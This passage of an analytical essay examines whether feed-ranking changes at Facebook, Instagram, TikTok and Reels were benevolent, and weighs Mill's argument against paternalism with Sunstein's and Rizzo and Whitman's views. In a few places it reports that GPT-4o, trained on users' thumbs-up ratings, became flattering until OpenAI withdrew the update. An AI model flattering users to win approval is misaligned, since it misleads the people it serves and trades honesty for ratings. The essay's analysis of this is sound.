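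Using predicted "worth your time" answers in ranking had already cut views of misinformation by 12% in the 15-day test described earlier, although the question does not mention truth. The quality-rule holdout still showed an effect in the wrong direction after a month, which is longer than this test ran. The short duration matters less here because a new ranking changes what people see immediately, while people take time to decide to give up on Facebook. But people who post false stories had little time to adapt, so the 12% reduction may not have lasted.

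Meta ran a much larger test on Reels, Facebook's short videos. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) explains that Meta asked a random sample of viewers "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale and used the answers in ranking. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives results from more than 10 million users. High ratings rose 5.4%, low ratings fell 6.84%, total engagement rose 5.2% and violations of the site's rules fell 0.34%.

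Meta also says that retention improved. In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention, although several platforms had told them privately that their models' predictions of those answers were correlated with it. The rise in ratings is less surprising, because Meta had trained the model to predict answers of this kind. The survey question is also a poor guide to what is good for Ana, because comedy clips match her interests perfectly at one in the morning, and a model that finds better ones may keep her up until three.

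### A test the platforms did not run

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where outside researchers changed people's feeds for six months, one of the five rankings came close to a clear success. It promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage. Stray and colleagues found that it reduced affective polarization by 0.042 standard deviations and increased people's general trust, without a significant decline in their reported experiences. They suspect the effects had stabilized by the end of the six months, since users usually take about three months to adjust to a new ranking.

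However, this ranking's effect on polarization was not statistically distinguishable from that of the version that only promoted constructive posts, so the experiment does not show that demoting outrage caused the effect.

### Retention gains and published successes

None of the companies' results is a gain in well-being.

| Change | What the ranking used | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's quality rules | Scores for faults such as clickbait | Activity after two years |
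| YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos | A classifier's labels | Watch time after three months |
| Instagram's cuts in notifications | Estimated effect on activity; repetition | Fewer notifications, with no loss of engagement in the 2022 case |
| Facebook's dislike model | Dismissals and other negative feedback | Survey answers; less inflammatory content |
| Facebook's 15-day test | Predicted "worth your time" answers | Fewer views of misinformation |
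| Reels | Answers about viewers' interests | Ratings, engagement and retention |

In the Tech Policy Press interview *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray defended retention as a sign of benefit, arguing that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. This is plausible, and retention reveals some harm that watch time hides, because people can leave a service that wastes their time. But it reveals the harm late. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of Ana's evenings, she keeps opening the app as the value of an evening falls from 10 to 1, so retention would not register the loss.

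Researchers also design surveys with retention in mind. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes a survey-based measure that its developers built into a live ranking system to capture long-term value. Such a survey may be a better measure than clicks, but it misses what retention misses if its developers judge it by how well it predicts who returns.

Companies also choose which results to publish. Moehring and colleagues say that companies don't disclose most holdout experiments. Facebook did not choose to publicize the findings on quality rules and dislikes, which came out through leaked documents and a journalist's book, but leakers and journalists also choose what to reveal.

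Picking the best of many results can inflate the apparent gain, even when everyone reports it honestly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* calls this the "winner's curse". Suppose a platform tests 100 changes that have no effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.2%. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best change will appear to produce a gain of about 0.5%. One remedy is to pick the winner using half of the data and measure its effect with the other half. This kind of luck probably doesn't explain a 5.2% rise in engagement among 10 million users, but it could explain many small published gains.

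### What the successes have in common

Most of these changes had a narrow target. To penalise clickbait, Facebook needed only reason to think that people who click on it are often disappointed, not a general theory of what is good for them. A narrow target removes some of the steps where errors can arise in turning an idea of what is good for users into a weight in a formula. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop drew the same lesson, which one platform summed up as "a narrow scope works". In another example, from 2020, Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe than in a holdout group, though no less common.

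Users' own reports guided the dislike model, the 15-day test and Reels, while the companies relied on their own standards to demote clickbait and "trashy" videos. Long tests showed that those demotions were beneficial. The other changes seemed beneficial without a long test, although a longer test might have changed that conclusion.

The companies could undo the failed changes as well as the successful ones. Facebook could have lowered the points for comments on any day in 2018, and OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days. But Facebook's managers had not agreed in advance on a measure that would make them reverse MSI.

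Companies have little reason to publish a matching list of narrow, user-guided changes that failed, so none exists. These features are therefore sensible precautions more than proven causes of success.

### Long holdouts

Moehring and colleagues want every platform to start a new holdout each year, keep its users on that year's version for at least twelve months, and publish the combined results, including retention, surveys of users' experiences, and indicators of harm or benefit such as well-being. An independent auditor would check that the company had not let the holdout's feed get worse to make its new features look good. Users in the holdout would still receive changes meant only to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as those aimed at suicidal thoughts.

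Few platforms do anything like this. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, most run no holdout longer than a business quarter, and a small service slows its growth by withholding new features from a meaningful share of its users. By the power calculation in the previous section, a service with 200,000 users would have to put a fifth of them in the holdout and get all of them to answer a survey to detect an effect of 0.02 SD on well-being.

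A yearly holdout also tests all of a year's changes together, so if users on the new version are less satisfied, the company doesn't know which changes to reverse. No holdout can detect harm that reaches both groups, such as nastier posts from political parties.

### Controls that people use

Controls let users directly correct a company's idea of what is good for them, by blocking a topic, asking for fewer posts of a certain kind or switching to another feed. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of their users use ranking controls, apart from choosing whom to follow. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed.

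One platform increased use of its controls as much as tenfold through design changes such as prompts and more visible buttons. Defaults can matter even more. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. For most users, then, the company's choice of default is the one that counts, which brings back the problem that controls were supposed to solve.

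Low use of controls may partly be a reasonable response to bad ones. Moehring and colleagues cite research in which people found controls hard to locate and saw little or no effect when they used them. Feeling in control is also not reliable evidence of having control. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray and colleagues cite studies in which fake controls made people more satisfied, and in which people failed to notice large effects of working controls. A company that judged its controls by satisfaction surveys could therefore keep controls that do nothing.

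Some of the workshop's participants hoped that people would use an AI assistant to describe the feed they want in ordinary language. Others doubted that users who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. Both kinds of control also depend on which of a user's wishes they record. One person may block dieting videos because they worsen an eating disorder, while another with the same disorder may ask for more of them. Stray and colleagues leave open whether a platform should ever override the second request.

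### Users who help to set the objective

Controls adjust a feed whose purpose the company has already chosen. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recommending With, Not For* that users, creators and others affected should help choose that purpose. Designers usually try their own idea on existing data, perhaps show it to a few users, and then run an A/B test. Users mainly evaluate the idea, and can express only what the designers decided to measure.

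Facebook made meaningful social interactions (MSI) its goal before it surveyed 69,000 people about which feedback they found meaningful. If users had helped choose that goal, they might have asked why an argument between strangers should count at all.

Ekstrand and colleagues take their alternative from participatory design, which began in Scandinavian labour movements as a way to give workers a say over workplace technology. Designers and users typically meet in workshops, where they may tell stories about their needs, build rough prototypes and imagine future systems. For a feed, they would also decide together what counts as success and how to interpret the tests.

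The field has few examples of how to let users set a system's objective. A workshop can hold perhaps a few dozen people, while a large platform has billions of users who want different things. When Stray and colleagues drew up their list of values for recommender systems, the Partnership on AI consulted about 40 people from its member organisations, who rated the values and discussed them in small groups. This provided useful expert advice, but it did not let users set the objective. Wider participation would not settle conflicts between values. Free expression can still make others feel unsafe, and a majority might vote for the one-sided political feed that participants in Milli and colleagues' study seemed to prefer.

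Participation also leaves much of the power with the people who run the project. Ekstrand and colleagues note that in traditional participatory design, the project leader may choose the values and the team members, designers make the technical decisions, and lay users influence the design mainly by reacting to prototypes. A platform that picks the participants and the agenda could hold many workshops without changing its own idea of what is good for people.

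## Whether these systems were benevolent

Anyone who uses Facebook's feed as an example of well-meant steering gone wrong has to show that the steering was well meant. "Benevolent" can describe a motive, an objective, or a justification. A motive is benevolent if the people with the power to decide acted for users' good. An objective is benevolent if the system and the teams who tune it optimize for some measure of that good. A justification is benevolent if the company presents a change as good for users, whether or not it is.

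Suppose Ana's video app has three owners in turn. The first is a founder who worries that her users sleep too little. She asks her engineers to make users' evenings calmer, and they promote relaxing videos, ranked by how long people watch them. Her motive is benevolent, but the feed still optimizes for watch time, and nobody has told Ana about any of this.

An investment fund then buys the app. It only wants to avoid a fine that a regulator has threatened, so it ranks videos by how Ana would probably answer if asked the next morning whether her evening was well spent. It tells her only that the app has "a fresher look". The objective is now benevolent, but the motive and justification are not.

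The last owner goes back to maximizing watch time and adds a midnight pop-up that Ana can close with one tap. It advertises the pop-up as protection for her sleep but judges its success by newspaper coverage, so only the justification is benevolent. Ana probably sleeps best under the fund's ownership, even though the fund doesn't care about her.

### What a decision reveals about motives

Motives are hard to establish because what is good for users is often good for business too. Suppose a company makes a change whenever

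ΔP + aΔW > 0

where ΔP is the change in long-run profit it expects, ΔW is the total benefit to users it expects, and a is the profit it would give up for one unit of that benefit. For a company that cares nothing about its users, a is zero. Even that company makes every change that it expects to be profitable, so such changes reveal nothing about a.

A company's decisions are most informative about its benevolence when it expects users to gain and itself to lose. Suppose a change would make 100 million users slightly better off at a cost of $10 million. If the company goes ahead, it values the benefit at more than ten cents per user. If it refuses, it either values the benefit at less than that or doubts that users would benefit.

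### Facebook's motives

By this test, Zuckerberg's promise in January 2018 is weaker evidence of benevolence than it first appears. He was willing to have users spend less time on the site, but he also predicted that the change would be good for the business in the long term, so he wasn't offering to give up expected profit. He was still taking a risk, since that prediction could have been wrong.

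Staff also wanted the change because they feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Hagey and Horwitz report that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, the kind someone might write when their dog dies, had been declining for years despite Facebook's efforts to stop the decline. The teams that studied the problem never fully explained it, but concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of the cause. The theory about well-being and the worry about engagement therefore led to the same remedy, less video and more contact between friends.

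Some details of the MSI score fit a commercial motive better than a concern for well-being. Setting points partly by how much more people would post is an odd way to measure well-being, but it makes sense for a company trying to reverse a fall in posting. But the News Feed team also surveyed people about what they found meaningful and gave fewer points for interactions between strangers. A company that wanted only more activity would have had less reason to do either.

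In an internal training video, an employee spoke of the company's "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and also said, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." The November 2018 memo on angry comments put "ethical issues aside" and argued from long-term cost, comparing the feed to fast food, according to Metz. Employees who care a great deal about users may still make business arguments like these, because they may have to persuade colleagues who are responsible for growth.

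Facebook may have given outsiders different reasons for the changes too. It told users that the changes were for their well-being. Brad Parscale, who led digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that in June 2018 Facebook executives described the changes to Republicans as a way to counter misinformation. Parscale thought that talk of a "healthy" feed was a cover for showing fewer conservative videos, though he had a political interest in that view.

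In April 2020 the company's motives conflicted more clearly. Facebook was already giving less weight to downstream MSI (the credit a post got for expected reactions to its reshares) on civic and health posts, and was making changes in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. But Zuckerberg would not launch a wider change if it materially reduced MSI. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," Stepanov told colleagues after briefing him.

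Hagey and Horwitz take this as a decision to protect engagement. But MSI was also Facebook's official measure of what was good for users, so someone who still believed in it could have refused for users' sake. Facebook's response when MSI hurt the business makes this less likely. In 2018, after MSI had reduced the number of daily users in India, Facebook settled on a mix of MSI and video for 11 countries. It would compromise on MSI across whole countries to keep its users, but only for certain subjects and places to reduce false posts. Different people may have made these decisions, but together the decisions suggest that Facebook was treating MSI more as a measure of activity than of well-being.

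When staff looked that July for an "externally defendable" weight for angry reactions, both options they put to the communications department were steep cuts from 1.5 points. The search is less damning than it sounds, because they were asking only how far to cut the weight. They chose zero, so concern for appearances may even have made the formula better for users.

Both commercial interest and a sincere wish to benefit users probably motivated the launch of MSI. By 2020, the commercial motive seems to have prevailed when the two conflicted.

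### Hidden like counts

Instagram's experiment with hiding likes is a better test of motive, because the company measured both what the feature did for users and what it cost. The feature, known internally as Project Daisy, hid the number of likes on a post from everyone except its author. According to internal documents described in *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a working paper from a team at the Harvard Kennedy School, Daisy was meant to relieve teenagers' anxiety about likes and reduce harmful comparison, but also to signal that the company "cares about wellbeing" and improve its reputation.

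Instagram surveyed roughly 2,700 younger users with hidden likes and a similar number without. These were their average answers after seven weeks, where a higher number means more.

| Question | Likes visible | Likes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How much did you care about the number of likes you received? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
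| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |

Daisy reduced comparison without making people feel better about their feeds. This fits the results Cunningham and colleagues cite, in which negative comparison fell 2% and general well-being did not change. Daisy also reduced Instagram's comments by about 2% and its revenue by about 1% (±0.9 points).

Facebook tested Daisy too, in Australia, where hiding likes lowered the MSI points people gave through comments by 0.8% and through reactions by 1.7%. By the company's own measure, a feature meant to improve people's well-being had made their interactions less meaningful.

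The researchers at Meta tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram, but called it "a judgment call" because their findings did not strongly support it. They cited the enthusiasm of policy makers, journalists and academics in its favour. The launch plan included making sure the parent company got credit. A later document discussed blocking the launch because Daisy missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram released it in May 2021, 14 months after the planned date, as an option that users had to turn on.

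Facebook (2021) said it was letting people choose whether to hide like counts because hiding them had been "beneficial for some and annoying to others". The Harvard paper objects that showing the counts by default protected commercial interests at teenagers' expense. Only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, against 35% when counts were hidden by default. If the benefit and the lost revenue are both proportional to the number of people with hidden counts, the opt-in version produced only about 2% (0.72/35) as much of each as a hidden default.

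However, the same figures give some support to Facebook's explanation. When like counts were hidden by default, 65% of people turned them back on, even though few people usually change their settings. A company that cared only about its users could reasonably have left the counts visible for most of them. It would have had a better case for hiding them by default for younger users, who compared their likes with other people's more often than older users did.

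The paper also criticises Meta for dropping the Facebook version, on the grounds that teenagers there benefited too. The paper's own data are less clear. Compared with the control group, younger Facebook users with hidden likes worried less about others judging them, but were also less likely to think that hiding likes would improve Facebook for them. Meta eventually gave Facebook users the same option in May 2021.

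### TikTok's screen-time limit

In March 2023, shortly before its chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, testified to Congress, TikTok announced a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers. After an hour, the app prompts them to enter a passcode, which they set themselves, to keep watching. They can also change the time limit or turn the feature off.

Most of the evidence about TikTok's reasons comes from a lawsuit by the Kentucky Attorney General (2024). The state had tried to black out passages that summarised internal documents, but Louisville Public Media (2024) was able to read them. According to the complaint, TikTok chose 60 minutes because research recommended an hour or less of social media a day for adolescents. It then judged the feature by three measures, which included "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage" but not a reduction in the time teenagers spent. The company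 would accept a fall of up to 10% in that time, but would reconsider the design if the fall was larger.

In TikTok's experiment, average daily use fell from 108.5 minutes to about 107, a drop of 1.4%. Even the largest drop TikTok was prepared to accept would have left the average at about 98 minutes. Cutting it to an hour, as the limit's name suggests, would have required a drop of 45%, far more than TikTok would have accepted.

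Part of this has an innocent explanation, since a company may want to review any feature with an unexpectedly large effect, and a prompt leaves teenagers free to decide for themselves. But Kentucky also alleges that the fall was much smaller than TikTok expected and that the company did nothing to make the feature more effective. In an internal meeting, an executive said another tool, videos that tell people to take a break, was a good talking point but "not altogether effective". A month after announcing the limit, Chew said publicly that TikTok's goal was not to maximise time spent.

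TikTok responded that the complaint relied on cherry-picked quotes and outdated documents (KSL's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*). In February, the Scott Circuit Court (2026) refused to dismiss Kentucky's case, and in May a judge allowed similar claims by Massachusetts to proceed (Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Ruled Not Immune From Massachusetts' Addiction Claims* (2026)). Neither ruling decides whether the allegations are true. If they are, little about TikTok is benevolent except its justification, as with the last owner of Ana's app.

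### The objection from commercial motive

These cases may result more from the pursuit of profit than from mistaken benevolence. The Hawaii Attorney General (2025) quotes TikTok's statement that its advertising model "encourages optimization for time spent in the app" and gives companies an incentive to grow at their users' expense. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. TikTok Inc* (2026), the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General quotes another internal document, in which staff wrote that addiction had made them "realize the consequences of optimizing for engagement and retention metrics".

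Meta called off Project Mercury, its study of people who stopped using Facebook, which raises the same suspicion. Even if the method was flawed, as Meta says, a company that badly wanted to know whether it was helping people would have had reason to design a better study. The Jakarta Post (2025) also reports the school districts' allegations about the project.

The objection matters because a company that misjudges what is good for its users needs better measures and advice, while one that knows what is good for them and chooses profit instead needs different incentives.

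One reply is that every institution that steers people has mixed motives. Schools want pupils to learn but also to fill their places, and governments that promote public health also want to win elections. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms care about the quality of what they show partly for ethical reasons, but also to keep users and to satisfy advertisers, regulators, app stores and the media. If benevolence required pure motives, almost nobody would qualify.

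This reply shows that a commercial motive doesn't rule a case out, but some cases are still much better examples than others, depending on which motive caused the failure. One test is whether a charity with the same beliefs and data would have made the same mistake.

| Decision | Would a charity have made the same mistake? |
|---|---|
| Counting comments as signs of meaning when MSI began | Quite possibly, though it would have had less reason to set points by how much people posted |
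| Refusing the wider change to reshares in 2020 | Probably not, given two years of internal warnings |
| Making hidden likes opt-in | Perhaps, but it is unclear that this was a mistake |
| Judging a time limit by public trust, as Kentucky alleges | No |
| Rewarding GPT-4o for users' thumbs-up ratings | Quite possibly |
| Adding news to feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge | Yes, since outside researchers did it |

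The objection applies least to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, because the platforms did not choose its rankings and the researchers were not trying to earn money from the feeds. Adding news reduced hostility between the parties but made users' reported experiences slightly worse. This is a mild example, however. The researchers were aiming more at the good of society than at the good of each user, and they looked for the side effect and published it.

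GPT-4o's flattery is also a fairly good example of a benevolent system misjudging what is good for its users. OpenAI had a commercial interest in approval, since satisfied users are more likely to subscribe, but anyone who wanted to build a helpful assistant might have rewarded answers that people rated highly. OpenAI also withdrew the flattering update within days, even though users in its A/B test had seemed to like it.

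Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) formula only partly fits the description of a benevolent system that misjudged what was good for its users. Its launch is a reasonable example of people acting on a mistaken idea of what is good for users, though they also had a commercial reason to find that idea attractive. But the longer Facebook kept the formula after its own staff had reported the problems, the less a mistaken idea can explain the decision to keep it.

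## Mill's argument that well-meant interference usually errs

John Stuart Mill gave a general reason to expect interference to fail even when it is well meant. In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". People who interfere have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, and even true ones are easy to misapply to a life seen only from outside. The person concerned knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances, and cares more about how their life goes. Mill therefore wanted the person who lives with the consequences to make the decision.

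Mill had laws and social pressure in mind. For a feed or a chat assistant, where the steerer is the company that sets the objective, his argument might run as follows:

1. The steerer acts on a general model of what is good for people.
2. Each person knows their own case better than the steerer does.
3. The people who bear the steerer's errors cannot correct them.
4. So steering people for their own good will often misfire.

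The claim about correction goes slightly beyond Mill's text, but it helps explain why he cared who bears the consequences. People who suffer from their own mistakes have a reason to stop making them. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is likely but not certain, because a general model may be good enough and people may ignore what they know about themselves.

Mill also limited the argument to adults and to conduct that mainly affects the person concerned. He thought the public was more often right than wrong about people's duties to others, because on those questions it is judging its own interests. Several well-known cases therefore fall partly or wholly outside his argument, including TikTok's time limit for teenagers and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tried to reduce hostility between political parties. The argument applies most directly to attempts like Facebook's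 to improve adults' own lives through meaningful social interactions (MSI).

### What personal data adds

Platforms know much more about individuals than the officials of Mill's day did. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard legal scholar who wrote *Nudge* with the economist Richard Thaler, thinks this could make steering more accurate. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he argues that AI-powered "choice engines" could help people overcome biases and a lack of information while preserving their autonomy. If Mill's case for freedom rests on people knowing best what is good for them, it weakens once a machine knows this better than they do.

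But Facebook's ranking formula used personal data only to predict each user's behaviour. Facebook's judgement about what was good for users lay in the weights given to those predictions, and the weights were the same for everyone, so a long comment counted for as much whether Juan enjoyed arguments or dreaded them.

To personalise that judgement, a company would need records of what turned out well for Juan, but it has far more records of what he clicked. Survey answers are the nearest substitute, but platforms predict them poorly. More data on Juan's behaviour would help predict his comments but would not show whether commenting is good for him. Chat assistants may get more of the relevant information, since people tell them about their lives, but Ana's assistant still has only her account of the quarrel with her sister.

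A company with worse intentions can also use personal data, such as when Ana's willpower gives out, to prolong her evening instead of ending it. Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, warns that self-interested actors might use such systems to exploit people's biases.

### What people know about their own use

Evidence that people often act against their own plans challenges Mill's claim that they know their own case best. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly defends coercive paternalism. She argues that people predictably choose bad means to their own ends, so a law that stops them can serve goals they already have. In *Hayekian behavioral economics* (2021), Sunstein cites Conly when discussing whether such findings justify new mandates and bans. He asks why we should insist on freedom of choice if we know that people's choices lead them in the wrong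 direction.

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured how far people's phone use departs from what they want. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit once they reached it.

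Of the participants offered the tool, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end, although nobody paid them to do so. The tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. In a separate random assignment, some people received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes less per day during that time and 19 minutes less per day in the three weeks afterwards, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Using a model fitted to these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, amplified by habit, cause 31% of use.

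The estimate supports Conly's view that people choose against their own goals. The experiment also supports Mill, because people mostly knew about the problem. Those who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by only about 4%. Participants lacked willpower more than self-knowledge, and many used the tool to enforce limits they had chosen themselves. An outsider's judgment of what was good for them would have added little to what they already knew.

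The participants had volunteered, the study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys walked people through setting limits that matched their own ideals. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. The payments improved an index of well-being, mainly through better concentration, but changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant. So it isn't clear that people feel much better even when they use their phones closer to the amount they want.

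Conly's argument is also easier to apply to smoking than to a Facebook feed. Almost nobody wants lung cancer, so a legislator can be fairly confident that cigarettes work against smokers' own goals. Facebook's belief that people needed more conversation and less video was partly about what their goals should be, so it gets less support from Conly's argument, which is about choosing better means to the goals people already have.

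### How much a steerer has to know

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman defend a position close to Mill's. They draw on Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners cannot gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, argue that paternalists who want to serve people's own preferences need to know:

- what each person would want if they reasoned well;
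- how strong each of their biases is;
- what they already do to control themselves;
- how their biases interact;
- whether outside help will weaken their self-control;
- how all of this varies between people.

Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, illustrate the point about self-control with someone who eats dessert only at weekends. An observer might think this person keeps breaking a diet that they are following. Similarly, Ana may allow herself one long evening of comedy a week, which an app would record as a lapse. Biases can also offset each other. Someone who undervalues future rewards but overestimates how large they will be may put in about the right amount of effort, and correcting only the overestimate would make them do too little.

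People can be biased in opposite directions. In one study that Rizzo and Whitman cite, 29% of people gave too much weight to the present in decisions about money, while 37% gave too much weight to the future. A single policy for both groups would help some people and push others further from what they want.

These are real obstacles, but a steerer needs less knowledge than the list suggests to improve matters on average. Suppose each user watches b minutes a day more than would be best for them, and their loss is the square of that gap. If a company cuts everyone's viewing by c minutes, the average loss becomes

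Var(b) + (b̄ − c)²

where b̄ is the average excess and Var(b) is its variance across users. Without a cut, the average loss is Var(b) + b̄². The cut therefore lowers the average loss if c is more than zero and less than twice b̄. The company has to know that people watch too much on average and avoid cutting more than twice the right amount, but it needs to know nothing about any particular user.

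Suppose Ana and Juan use the same app. Ana watches 60 minutes more than is good for her, while Juan watches exactly as much as is good for him. The company cuts each person's viewing time by 30 minutes.

| | Loss before the cut | Loss after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60² = 3,600 | 30² = 900 |
| Juan | 0 | 30² = 900 |
| Total | 3,600 | 1,800 |

The total loss halves, but Juan is worse off because of a problem he doesn't have. Rizzo and Whitman argue that a planner needs some way to weigh some people's gains against others' losses. Letting people set their own limits avoids much of this conflict, since Ana can cut an hour and Juan can cut nothing.

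The calculation also assumes that the company is changing the right thing. If Ana is harmed by watching late at night rather than by how long she watches, an app that cuts 30 minutes of viewing from her lunch break does her no good. With MSI, Facebook rewarded conversation but encouraged quarrels as well, so knowing that people needed more contact with friends did not help it much.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

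Sunstein and Thaler try to meet objections like Mill's by evaluating a nudge by whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". The company can then rely on people's own verdicts and needs no theory of the good. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of case.

| Situation | Example from Sunstein | Similar case on a platform |
|---|---|---|
| People already know what they want | Text messages remind a heart patient to take pills he wants to take | Juan asks to see his cousin's posts first |
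| People want to resist a temptation | Graphic warnings help a smoker to quit | Ana asks the app to lock her out at midnight |
| The nudge shapes what people want | Employees prefer whichever health plan they get by default | A feed gives Juan a taste for what it shows him |

The standard works well when people already have a clear goal. Sunstein compares nudges toward such a goal to a satellite navigation device: the driver chooses the destination and the device finds the route. Most feeds, however, give users no place to state a goal.

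When the nudge shapes what people want, incompatible choices may each meet the standard. If Juan's feed shows him either local news or dog videos for six months, he may come to value whichever he sees, and could honestly say that the feed had improved his life. Sunstein accepts that the standard gives no single answer here and that someone has to investigate people's welfare directly. The standard still rules out changes that people dislike afterwards.

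The economist Robert Sugden thinks the problem is deeper. In *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), he argues that if a person's judgement depends on the context, we cannot use it to decide which context to put them in. A patient whose doctor stresses the benefits of an operation may agree to it, then read about the risks on a website and wish he hadn't, in which case the nudge has not settled his view. Thaler and Sunstein could appeal to what he would want if he were fully informed and free of bias, but Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that this conflicts with behavioural economists' finding that people have no stable ranking of their options.

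Sugden accepts the standard for people who recognise that they lack self-control, but doubts that there are many of them. When Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online and asked whether they had any problem with self-control, 70% said they did. Sugden replied that the question set a very low bar, and proposed counting how many people use tools that restrict their own choices. The phone experiment in effect ran that test, and for its volunteers the 78% result is much better evidence than the survey.

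In *Come on, man! On errors, choice, and Hayekian behavioral economics*, Sunstein says that his criterion is human welfare, not respect for choices. For the harder cases, this standard leads back to measuring welfare directly, which platforms find very difficult.

### Who corrects the errors

Rizzo and Whitman argue that business owners learn about their own circumstances because they have the means and the motive. Ana has both when she wakes up tired. The app's makers do not feel her tiredness, so they learn about it only if she tells them or they ask.

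Whether users can correct errors in how they are steered depends on the system. GPT-4o's users could see its flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The MSI points were invisible to Facebook's users, and the company took about two years to start fixing the part that rewarded reshares. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that designers remain the "arbiters" of how a system works and what counts as success, even when they know a lot about users' needs.

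Bearing the consequences doesn't guarantee that people correct their own errors either. In the phone experiment, people in the control group underestimated their future use in every survey, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. Mill's argument depends only on users correcting their own errors faster than a company does. This is plausible for a bad night's sleep, which Ana notices by morning, but less plausible for a false belief, which she may never notice.

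### No feed is neutral

A defender of ranking can object that a feed has to put its posts in some order, so its designers cannot simply leave users alone. Even showing the newest posts first favours people who post often, and in the 2020 experiment it showed users more content from untrustworthy sources. On this view, Mill's warning about interference does not apply, and we can only compare models of what is good for people and choose the one that does least harm. Sunstein similarly recommends that policymakers compare the harm from people's own errors with the harm from errors they would introduce by trying to correct them.

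The objection is right that every feed needs some order, so errors in a ranking model are not enough to condemn it. But some orders depend much more than others on a theory of what is good for users. Showing the newest posts first needs no such theory. Juan can predict what he will see, and if he misses his cousin's posts, he can go to her page. Quietly ranking comedy lower after midnight depends on a belief about what Ana needs, and she can't work around a change she hasn't noticed.

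Users can also choose how their feed is ordered. If Juan picks one of several feeds, he draws on what he knows about his own life, although the company still designed the options and set the default.

Mill's argument then supports a weaker conclusion than his own. If two feeds seem to serve users about equally well, a company should prefer the one that depends more on what users have chosen and less on its own theory of what is good for them. This does not always favor chronological feeds, which may do worse on measures that users themselves care about.

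### Influence that people do not notice

Mill's principle in *On Liberty* applies to "compulsion and control", whether by legal penalties or by the moral pressure of public opinion. Mill thought people could give someone advice, and even press it on them unasked, as long as that person remained the final judge. A feed that puts a clip about sleep at the top of Ana's screen does not compel her, so his principle does not directly forbid it.

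Mill's argument about knowledge still applies. A company can misjudge what Ana needs whether it locks her out or rearranges her clips. A wrong guess usually does less damage if the company only rearranges the clips, because she can search for something else. Mild steering is therefore easier to justify than a ban based on equally weak evidence.

In another respect, unnoticed influence is worse than open coercion. Mill expected people of independent character to rebel against anyone who tried to force them to be prudent. Rebellion does harm, but it shows the authorities that they have made a mistake. If Ana doesn't know that the app has changed her feed, she can't rebel against the change, and the company may take her silence for approval. Mill accepted advice because people can weigh the reasons for it, but nobody has given Ana any reasons to weigh.

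### From a few cases to a general rule

The documented failures fit Mill's argument, but they can't show how often well-meant steering goes wrong. Most of the evidence comes from a few companies, and much of it from Meta alone, so the cases share managers, methods and commercial pressures. Many of the failures became public through leaks, while companies chose to publish some of the successes.

This kind of selection can make almost any failure rate look high or low. Suppose 20% of well-meant changes fail. If outsiders hear about half the failures but only a tenth of the successes, failures will make up 56% of the cases they know about. If they hear about a tenth of the failures and half the successes, failures will make up about 5%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

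Mixed motives weaken the inference further. When a company keeps a harmful formula because it is profitable, the case supports a warning about incentives more than Mill's warning about ignorance. People can also disagree about which cases count as failures, because there is no agreed measure of welfare. For example, Facebook found that MSI made no difference to general well-being, which counts as a failure only if we judge MSI by its stated purpose.

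The cases are better evidence of how steering can fail than of how often it does. Anyone who builds a similar system has reason to look for faults like the credit MSI gave to hostile comments and the reward GPT-4o received for flattery. But Facebook's clickbait rules and several other narrow changes seem to have benefited users, so the cases do not show that such steering usually fails.

### The manipulator who never errs

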